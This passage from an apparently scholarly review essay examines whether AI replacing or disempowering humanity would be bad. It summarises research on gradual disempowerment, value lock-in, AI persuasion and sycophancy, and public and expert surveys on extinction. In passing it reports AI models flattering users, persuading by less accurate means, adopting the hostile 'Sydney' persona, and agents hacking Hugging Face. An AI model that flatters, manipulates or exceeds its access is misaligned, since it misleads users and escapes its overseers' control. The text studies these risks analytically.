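Some objections to replacement don't depend on how good the successors are or on loyalty to our species. One is that an AI that kills people who want to live wrongs them, and the happiness of those who come later can't make up for it, just as a murderer can't justify the killing by raising a happy family in his victim's house. This objection isn't speciesist, because it would be equally wrong for people to kill conscious, peaceful machines to make room for more children.

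It doesn't apply to the kind of extinction Shiller has in mind, in which people freely decide to have no children. But a voluntary handover of power is harder to arrange than voluntary childlessness. If 90 per cent of people voted to let an AI govern the world permanently, the other 10 per cent would lose their share of control without agreeing to it, as would children too young to vote. Faggella's test is whether "you" would gladly prefer the successor to decide, and different people will answer differently. A handover that people could later reverse would be easier to justify, although a superintelligence might be able to make sure that they never wanted to reverse it.

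### When would replacement be good?

Even if nobody's rights were violated, the various theories of value disagree about what would make a world of AI successors better than the alternative:

| What matters | Conditions for replacement to be good |
|---|---|
| The sum of well-being (the total view) | The successors are capable of well-being, and the total is greater than it would be if humans continued, alone or alongside AIs |
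| People who exist or will exist anyway (a person-affecting view) | The change makes these people better off, for example by giving them longer or richer lives. The happiness of successors who would not otherwise exist doesn't count in its favour |
| Humanity's own final value | The gain is large enough to outweigh the loss of humanity, or the successors carry on whatever gave humanity this value |
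| Knowledge, art and justice | The successors achieve more than people would have. On some versions, they needn't be conscious |
| Reducing suffering | The successors and everything they create suffer less than people and animals would have |
| Benatar's asymmetry between pleasure and pain | The successors can't suffer at all |

A future in which AI replaces humans should also be compared with one in which both live side by side. On the total view, even if AIs would have better lives than ours, replacement is better than coexistence only if they would produce more wellbeing than humans from the small share of resources needed to keep humanity going, and if that gain outweighs any distress people feel about dying out. These conditions could be met, since a utilitarian who thinks AIs are much more efficient at producing wellbeing has no reason to stop at giving them 99.8 per cent of the resources.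 But the remaining 0.2 per cent would add very little, and most of the other views would count the end of humanity as a serious loss or as no improvement.

The views also disagree about which successors would be best. Benatar would have no objection to machines that felt nothing, but they would be worthless on the total view. A large population of blissful minds with no interest in science or art would be good on the total view but would disappoint someone who cares about human achievement. A designer who wanted to create a worthy successor would first have to choose between these theories, and a mistake could be permanent. Someone unsure which theory is right therefore has a reason to preserve people, who can still change their minds.

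## Could AI damage human values while people survive?

Keeping people alive doesn't guarantee that they will still be able to change their minds, or that their decisions will make any difference. AI could leave everyone healthy and comfortable and still destroy things that people value. There are at least four ways this could happen. Imagine a small town that governs itself through public meetings:

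- Erosion: people stop holding the value. The residents come to find the meetings tiresome and no longer care who runs the town.
- Disempowerment: people hold the value but can't act on it. They still meet and vote, but AI systems control the budget and the police, and the votes change nothing.
- Pointlessness: the activity that the value depended on no longer has a purpose. AI solves every problem so well, and so much in the way residents want, that they have nothing left to debate.
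- Lock-in: one set of values becomes permanent. The town adopts a charter that no later generation can amend, and an AI enforces it.

Protecting people from one of these losses can expose them to another. Someone who feared only erosion might welcome the charter, because it could require the meetings to continue forever.

### How people might stop caring

Technology often changes moral beliefs without anyone intending it. Mechanical ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, so people had to decide whether doctors could take the body's organs. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) uses the concept of brain death to show that such changes depend partly on the ideas people use to understand a new technology.

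Larger changes in values may follow from how a society lives. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, draws on the historian Ian Morris's theory that the way a society gets its energy shapes its values. Foragers had to share food when they found it, and tended to be fairly equal. Farming societies relied on heavy manual labour, often by slaves, and came to see ranks and inequality as justified. Societies that burn fossil fuels tend to favour political and gender equality and tolerate much less violence. Danaher suggests that the kind of intelligence a society relies on may matter even more than its source of energy. If so, a society that depended mainly on machine intelligence might come to hold values that support that intelligence, at the expense of individual freedom or collective decision-making.

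*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that AI could change culture more dangerously than earlier technologies did. Until now, every idea has needed people to spread it. Harmful ideas have often spread anyway, but an idea that did enough damage to its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful idea could keep spreading even as it ruined the people who believed it. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily slip into the same character.

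AI companions could change what people expect of each other. A companion can offer unlimited patience and affection, which no human friend can. Someone who grew up with one might find ordinary friends demanding and gradually lose interest in relationships where both people have needs, perhaps without feeling that they had lost anything.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about how AI affects people's view of themselves. She compares language models to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have already written. If we rely on them to tell us who we are and what to do, we may repeat our past instead of working out something better. People may also start to see themselves as slow, unreliable machines and lose confidence in their own judgement. Vallor has argued elsewhere that moral skill needs practice, so people who hand difficult decisions to machines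 may become worse at making them, even if the machines' advice is excellent.

### How people might lose the power to act on their values

Most warnings about AI describe a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her main example, set in 2040, nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared. Fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance is everywhere. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For example, people who don't know which news to believe will find it harder to organise against surveillance.

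Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control that could happen without a collapse, while the economy was booming. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they can't function without them. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Businesses therefore need people both as workers and as customers. AI could end this dependence as follows:

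1. AI does most jobs better and more cheaply. Companies that keep human workers, or insist on human supervision, lose out to those that don't.
2. People earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments get their money from taxes on AI profits, and AI systems replace police officers, soldiers and officials. Governments then have less need of their citizens' work or consent. Some governments that live on oil revenue already show how this weakens the link between rulers and ruled.
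4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

People as a whole could lose control even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its operators asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments can't threaten to strike or withhold taxes, so they would have little power over a government that decided to pay them less.

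They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves the purposes of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems can outbid them for land and energy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let any of this happen. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the ways people resist. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

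Kulveit and colleagues' own example of the tobacco industry partly supports him. The industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes, but doctors, campaigners and courts fought back, and smoking has fallen sharply in many countries. This took a long time, though, and it worked in places where governments still needed voters' support. People could resist AI in the same way only while companies and governments still depended on them, so they would have to notice the danger before that dependence ended. Even then, countries might hesitate to limit AI for fear of falling behind their rivals.

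### What if nothing needs doing?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do all day if none of this went wrong and AI gave them whatever they wanted. Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem, because people could still play sport, study, bring up children and look after each other. But people do many of these things partly for practical reasons, and technology might meet those aims better. A drug might make people fitter than exercise does, a machine might put understanding directly into their brains, and a robot might be a better parent. Bostrom uses the term "deep redundancy" for the condition in which people no longer need to do anything to get what they want.

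He thinks such a life could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do in a game. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Some purposes also depend on a particular person doing something. A machine could write a better wedding speech than the bride's father, but the bride may want to hear what he has to say.

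These replies work better for some values than for others. Games can preserve skill and effort, but they can't preserve the satisfaction of having rescued someone who needed help. Someone who thinks this kind of usefulness is an important part of a good life will see its disappearance as a loss. But it would be strange to prevent the loss by keeping the problems, since nobody should have to die of cancer so that doctors can feel needed. Pointlessness therefore differs from the other three losses, because it may be worth accepting.

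### How one set of values could become permanent

Values have never been permanent, because rulers die, soldiers refuse orders and children disagree with their parents. AI could weaken all of these causes of change. A government with automated police could predict protests and stop them before they began, and it wouldn't need people willing to enforce its laws.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs could become fixed without anyone imposing them. Companies train language models on what people write and which answers they prefer. The models influence what people think, which in turn shapes the data used to train the next models. If you tell an AI your opinion and later hear it back, you may treat it as independent support, although it came partly from you.

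In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps getting new but imperfect evidence, and the AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result back to them. The group settles permanently on a wrong answer if:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 0 means ignoring someone's view, and trust of 1 means giving it as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough to make everyone's confidence in early mistakes grow faster than the evidence against them. With less trust, new evidence eventually corrects those mistakes.

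The threshold is low because the AI in the model adds up its users' confidence, as if they had formed their opinions independently. If it were only as confident as its average user, its trust in each of the 100 users would be 0.01. The group would then go permanently wrong only if users trusted the AI more than they trusted themselves.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on a political topic. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" without knowing that it got its views from them. On all four topics tested, the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can narrow opinion, but the simulated people received no new outside evidence and may not have responded as real people would.

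Applying either result to values requires a further argument, because the mathematical model concerns a question with a correct answer. Perhaps nothing corrects a mistaken value the way measurements correct a mistaken estimate. But people get some evidence about values from their own lives. For example, someone who suffers under an unjust rule has a reason to doubt it, even if a chatbot defends it.

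### What experiments have measured

There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

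Suppose that 40 per cent of such an effect survives each month. After a year without another conversation, almost nothing would be left. But if someone had one conversation every month, and each moved their opinion 9 points in the same direction, their opinion right after each conversation would eventually be about 15 points from where it began. On these assumptions, AI could influence opinion for as long as people kept using it, and the influence would fade if they stopped. Nobody has yet shown that the effects add up in this way.

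AI can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering replies as better, which gives companies a reason to keep providing them. The experiments measured what people thought and intended to do, but not whether their relationships later suffered.

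In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects from their own cultures. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Writing in a different style for one task is a much smaller change than giving up a culture's values, but a child who always wrote with such a tool might never learn their culture's style.

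The closest thing to evidence of the feedback loop is a study by Qiu and colleagues of a year of messages from 167,062 people who used OpenAI's models through a free website. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the study's main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three updates to the models. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues don't know what caused the drops, and people can write about fewer ideas without changing their minds about any of them.

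None of these studies shows a lasting change in values. They measured opinions on particular issues, intentions or the content of messages, usually over minutes or months, while a change in values could take a generation. They don't rule out such a change either, because a single conversation may have much less effect than growing up with an AI that gives advice every day. To detect one, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare them with similar people who used AI less or used a different system.

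### Values have always changed

Even a lasting change wouldn't necessarily be bad. Pleasants (2018), in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, points out that many of our parents and grandparents thought skin colour, gender or sexuality justified treatment that people now widely recognise as cruel and unjust. If people in 1800 had been able to make their values permanent, they might have preserved slavery. Danaher complains that discussions of AI risk often expect enormous changes in technology but assume that human values will stay much the same. He thinks this may lead people to overlook many good futures.

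This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks every departure from present values is a loss, but it doesn't show that future changes will be improvements. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (APA Blog, 2021) explains that calling a change moral progress requires a standard for progress and evidence that the change meets it. It also matters how past improvements came about. Slavery ended partly because enslaved people rebelled and described what had happened to them, and partly because campaigners could publish their arguments. An AI-run state that prevented all unrest, or a population that listened only to its chatbots, would lose some of the ways people have corrected their values before.

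*The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2022) emphasises that how people should respond also depends on what they can predict. If we knew that factory farming would horrify our grandchildren, we could ask whether they would be right and perhaps change our behaviour now. If we know only that they will disagree with us about something, we have a reason to keep our laws and institutions open to correction.

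### Corruption or improvement?

One test is whether people would endorse a change after careful reflection, knowing how it came about. As with radical enhancement, people might approve afterwards only because the change altered what they care about, or they might reject an improvement beforehand. A stricter version requires approval both before and after the change, with accurate information. The abolition of slavery might pass this version, because many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. But we can only guess what they would have said after reflection, because they are dead.

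A second test is whether the change happened without manipulation. This is easier to apply, because investigators can examine how an AI tried to influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made their models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which suggests that some of this persuasion would fail the test. The test shows more about whether an AI treated people with respect than about whether their new values are better, because honest arguments can lead people to bad conclusions and dishonest ones can spread good values.

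We can ask whether a change is reversible without knowing which values are right. If people can undo a change, a mistake will probably do much less harm. This is a good reason to try new ways of living with AI before making them permanent. But some improvements should be hard to reverse. Constitutions, for example, deliberately make it hard to take away basic rights. A reasonable compromise is to make rights hard to abolish quickly or by force while leaving people free to argue about them.

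Using AI to protect values would raise similar problems. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation shapes the next and resists the influence of the one before. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, later generations would be weaker, because they would have to live with that choice. Lewis also thought that people who treated all morality as something to redesign would have only their own impulses to guide them. *The Invention of Man* (2008), a reply to Lewis, observes that it has come to seem more likely since he wrote that people will be able to alter human motivation.

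In a series of essays about AI, Carlsmith discusses Lewis's argument and a similar complaint about AI alignment, that it seeks too much control over the values that will guide the future. He emphasizes that our values include tolerance, pluralism and helpfulness towards those who differ from us. Someone who shapes the future can therefore be guided by more than impulse, and can want later generations to be free to disagree. However, this works only if the people in charge hold those values. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) warns that the technology for directing future morality will probably belong to people who benefit from existing power structures, and that they could produce generations less willing to question oppression. Even if their intentions were good, she says, later people might rightly resent finding "our thumbprint on their moral scale".

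Parents and schools already shape children's values in this way, and nobody could bring up a child without doing so. But children can usually reject what they learned, partly because they meet people who learned something else. If the same few AI systems advised nearly everyone and enforced the rules, there might be nobody left to offer an alternative.

### When would the loss be existential?

Many dictatorships have done terrible damage to what people valued without permanently destroying most of the future's value, as an existential catastrophe would.

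Kulveit and colleagues think that even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own goals. But suppose everyone lived twice as well as today while AI systems controlled 99 per cent of the economy. On a person-affecting view, this might not be a loss. On the total view, the future might be excellent if the AI systems used their share to create happy minds, but almost all the potential value would be lost if they used it for calculations that benefited nobody. Someone who thinks self-government has great final value would regret the outcome in both cases.

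Gradual losses also fit the definition awkwardly. Suppose there are 50 changes, each of which permanently destroys 5 per cent of the value that remains. Together they destroy about 92 per cent, although no single change comes close to destroying half. One could treat the series as one event, or say that the catastrophe occurred when the later changes became almost unavoidable, but in either case people who watched only for a sudden disaster would miss it.

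| Loss | When it would be serious | When it would be existential |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | Many people lose interest in friendship or freedom, but later generations could rediscover them | People permanently stop wanting most of what would have made the future good |
| Disempowerment | People lose control of important institutions for decades | People can never regain control, and the systems that replace them produce little of value |
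| Pointlessness | Many people feel useless, although their lives are otherwise good | Useful effort accounts for most of what makes life good, and nothing could replace it |
| Lock-in | A harmful value dominates for centuries before people overturn it | A harmful value governs forever and rules out most of what could have been good |

Lock-in is especially dangerous because it could make the other losses permanent. If a society stopped caring about freedom, later generations might still learn to value it again from old books or from each other, unless an AI had orders to prevent it. Locking in good values would do less harm, and might do none if the values were exactly right, but nobody could correct any mistakes in them.

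## Who shares these value premises?

Most of the value claims behind arguments about AI risk come from philosophers and people who work on AI. One of the most influential is that killing everyone would be far worse than killing nearly everyone. Parfit expected most people to reject this claim, and psychologists have since tested his prediction.

### Do people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave members of the public a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in the order given here then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who thinks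 the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying is greater finds extinction "uniquely bad", as the researchers put it, although that difference involves only a quarter as many deaths.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups and gave each a different version of the question. The first group read the basic version. In the second group's version the victims were zebras, and in the third's the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. The fifth read that, unless everyone died, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

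The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. They recruited the 71 through online groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The table shows how many people in each sample found extinction uniquely bad.

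| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims that they overlook what happens afterwards. The zebra and sterility versions support this, because more people found extinction uniquely bad when no humans died. However, the sterility result was not statistically significant in the American sample.

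These percentages exclude everyone who ranked the three outcomes in a different order. Among those who saw the basic version, that was 17 per cent of the British group and 34 per cent of the students. If we count everyone, the British figures are 19 per cent for the basic version and 67 per cent for the wonderful future.

The large effect of describing a wonderful future doesn't show that people accept the total view. In that version, participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so some of them may have cared about that loss rather than about future happiness. They may also have inferred from the reminder which answer the researchers considered thoughtful. No group read about a long and miserable future, which might have had the opposite effect.

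A smaller survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers tested the total view more directly. It included a question about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint.

Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about the question carefully. But people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways, and philosophers such as Narveson and Finneron-Burns have thought carefully about extinction without agreeing with Parfit.

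### Bad, but not the top priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within about a century. They recruited participants online between 2022 and 2024. In two American samples, 69 per cent of 185 people and 66 per cent of 251 said it would be bad, as did 70 per cent of 143 people in a Chinese sample. Between 7 and 9 per cent of each sample said it would be good, and the rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, said neither.

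The number of people who chose "neither" is surprising, because most of the American participants said they had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. Some may have been judging the world afterwards rather than the deaths. Americans thought the strongest reasons for considering extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Many people therefore seem to care about the victims and also believe that extinction involves some further loss.

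The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on how they are asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

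This is because people set a high threshold for making prevention the top priority, not because they think extinction is almost impossible. The median American estimated a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century, but thought the chance would have to be 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then gave a median threshold of 9.5 per cent for human extinction, instead of 20, but they didn't give extinction a higher priority when they compared it with other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the size of a loss by its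 probability, which didn't change their priorities either. So even people who think extinction would be terrible may not accept the multiplication that makes a tiny reduction in the risk outweigh everything else.

The surveys don't show how many people would accept being replaced by AI. In one survey, Coleman and colleagues told participants that extinction meant "no human being will ever live anymore", so a participant could have been imagining an empty planet or a flourishing civilisation of conscious machines.

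### What AI researchers worry about

Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions depending on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Half of those who answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" put it at 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article also reports critics' complaint that such surveys encourage the worry they are meant to measure.

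In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently written papers on AI, and analysed replies from 4,260. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7 per cent). Another 4 per cent were most worried about whether people could control AI or align it with human values.

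These results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 95 per cent chance that criminals will use AI for fraud could reasonably say that fraud worries them most. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey can't establish this, because a danger that few people name first may still deserve a lot of work. The researchers surveyed also answered two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and some might answer differently now.

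Researchers were much more positive about AI than the British public. Nine per cent of researchers thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public in a separate survey. But both groups most often chose the same three harms as likely: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

O’Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of a professional association for AI researchers. Of these, 77 per cent would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than directly pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do roughly the full range of human mental work. Their reasons may have been practical as well as moral.

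### Do people disagree about values or predictions?

To find out where opinions about AI risk diverge, the researchers behind *Why They Disagree* studied transcripts of nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The method has four steps:

1. Two language models separately summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and break it into conclusions and premises. They also fill in premises that the guest left unstated. A third model compares the two versions and produces a final one.
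2. The models label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.
3. They pair each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one on the same topic, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and look for premises that can't both be true.
4. They separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

On existential risk, this produced 9,182 pairs of arguments, and the conclusions conflicted in 82 per cent of them. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments, and how often it was a root of the disagreement. (Definitions account for the remainder.)

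| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Present or past fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgement | 17% | 11% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about what will happen or what causes what, and only about a ninth were about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences, such as personal assistants that would block an AI's attempts to manipulate people. Yampolskiy thinks that permanently controlling a superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine, and that nobody would get a second chance.

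Values accounted for about a third of the disagreement over AI and human relationships. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for instance, doesn't dispute evidence that chatbots can reduce loneliness, but he thinks real human contact is better. That debate was small, though, so the greater role of values in it could be due to chance.

The results depend heavily on how well language models interpret what people say, particularly about values. The speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked only the first stage of the method, not the later comparison of arguments. The researchers also point to a separate project in which experts with opposing views discussed AI risk for months. That project also found that the experts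 disagreed mainly because of their forecasts and beliefs about causes.

Even if the method is reliable, counting disagreements doesn't show how much each one matters. A single value judgement can change a conclusion that depends on twenty predictions. Two podcast guests who agree that extinction is unacceptable may also disagree about whether the loss includes 10⁵⁸ future lives, but never discuss it because they are arguing about whether AI is dangerous at all. The study is good evidence that prominent people who argue about AI risk seldom argue about whether extinction would be bad, but much weaker evidence that they agree about how bad it would be.

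### Whose outlook is it?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked on existential risk, argued in 2021 that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. Grba (2025) explains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that this approach combines transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism, which holds that we should choose whatever is likely to have the best effects in the very distant future. Cremer and Kemp objected that ideas such as humanity's "potential" include these values without making them obvious. They also pointed out that most people in the field were white men from rich Western countries, so a small group with unusual values was deciding which disasters mattered and what everyone else should sacrifice to prevent them.

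They also complained that the field dismissed the possibility of stopping dangerous technologies. This criticism has less force now, because some people who warn about extinction are asking governments to ban the development of more powerful AI.

Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, objects to the idea of "humanity" itself. Bostrom wants to protect "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include beings very different from us, and Højme asks what values we could share with them. Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximise the chance of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Højme thinks the huge number of possible future people means that following this rule will always take priority over helping people alive now. Drawing on the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, he argues that a movement that prides itself on reason has created a new myth, in which progress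 towards posthumanity gives all of history its purpose. He also criticises concern for an abstract humanity that overlooks actual lives, using Judith Butler's work on whose lives people consider worth grieving.

This objection works well against a definition that could count humanity as surviving in the form of the AI that killed us, but less well against concern about a violent takeover, because the victims would be the people Højme thinks Bostrom neglects.

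In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres began using the label "TESCREAL" for a wider group of ideas, and in 2024 they published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (a libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that AI will soon transform everything), cosmism (the hope of spreading enhanced or digital life through space), rationalism (here an online community influenced by Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and argue that they have helped drive the race for artificial general intelligence. They say that people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of an AI apocalypse often share an ideal of vastly enhanced or digital beings.

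Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives a more detailed history and calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002 James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to emphasise safety and fairness to win more public support. Gleiberman argues that they then presented the same programme, including space settlement and superintelligence, as a way to protect future generations. The documents show that many of the people and ideas stayed the same, but not that the concern about safety was insincere, because someone who wants a technology can also come to believe that it is dangerous.

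Grba adds objections about money and character. Technology entrepreneurs have funded research on existential risk, and big AI companies could use fear of dangerous AI to argue that only they should be licensed to build AI. He also cites a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996 and apologised for in 2023, and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist. Much of the rest of his paper is about predictions. For example, he thinks nobody can reliably forecast superintelligence without a precise definition of intelligence, an objection that doesn't depend on whether Bostrom's values are right.

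### What the replies answer

Critics often conflate three objections to the value premises: that the premises are false, that few people share them, and that their origins discredit them. A reply to one objection may not answer another.

The usual reply to the charge about origins is that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. A company that sells smoke alarms has a motive to warn people about fires, but houses do burn down. If the company claims that your house has a 10 per cent chance of catching fire this year, its motive is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but you don't need one to know that dying in a fire would be bad. Similarly, the interests of AI companies and their critics are a reason to check their forecasts, but readers can judge for themselves whether it would be bad for everyone to die. People can still use the history of eugenics to see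 where to look for mistakes, for instance in an argument that ranks some kinds of lives above others.

Defenders can answer the charge that few people share their values by pointing out that very different moral views condemn killing everyone. A utilitarian can object to the lost happiness, a believer in human rights to the violation of those rights, and many religious people to the taking of innocent life. The surveys partly support this reply, since about two-thirds or more of participants in both the United States and China called extinction bad. But the reply doesn't extend to the further claim that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. On the basic version of Schubert's question, 86 per cent of people devoted to reducing existential risk accepted that claim, compared with about a fifth of the public.

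An unpopular value claim can still be true, so Cremer and Kemp's complaint is more convincing as the democratic argument that a small group shouldn't impose large sacrifices on everyone because of values most people don't hold. The same argument applies to people who build superintelligence in the hope of a posthuman future, because they expose everyone else to the risk.

The charge that the premises are false is harder to answer, because neither surveys nor the history of a movement can show whether the total view is right. Defenders can argue for the total view directly or make a case that doesn't depend on it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) recommends an international ban on developing more powerful AI because "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That reason appeals to anyone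 whose project needs living people, such as fighting poverty or discrimination. It also helps answer the charge that few people share the premises, since it doesn't require anyone to care about trillions of digital minds.

This argument relies on a high probability instead of an enormous future. According to the essay, it is perhaps more likely than not that AI will completely disempower humanity and that humanity will go extinct. If so, the risk is above the 30 or 40 per cent at which the median participants in Coleman and colleagues' surveys said extinction would become the top priority. A risk of 1 per cent would be far below that threshold.
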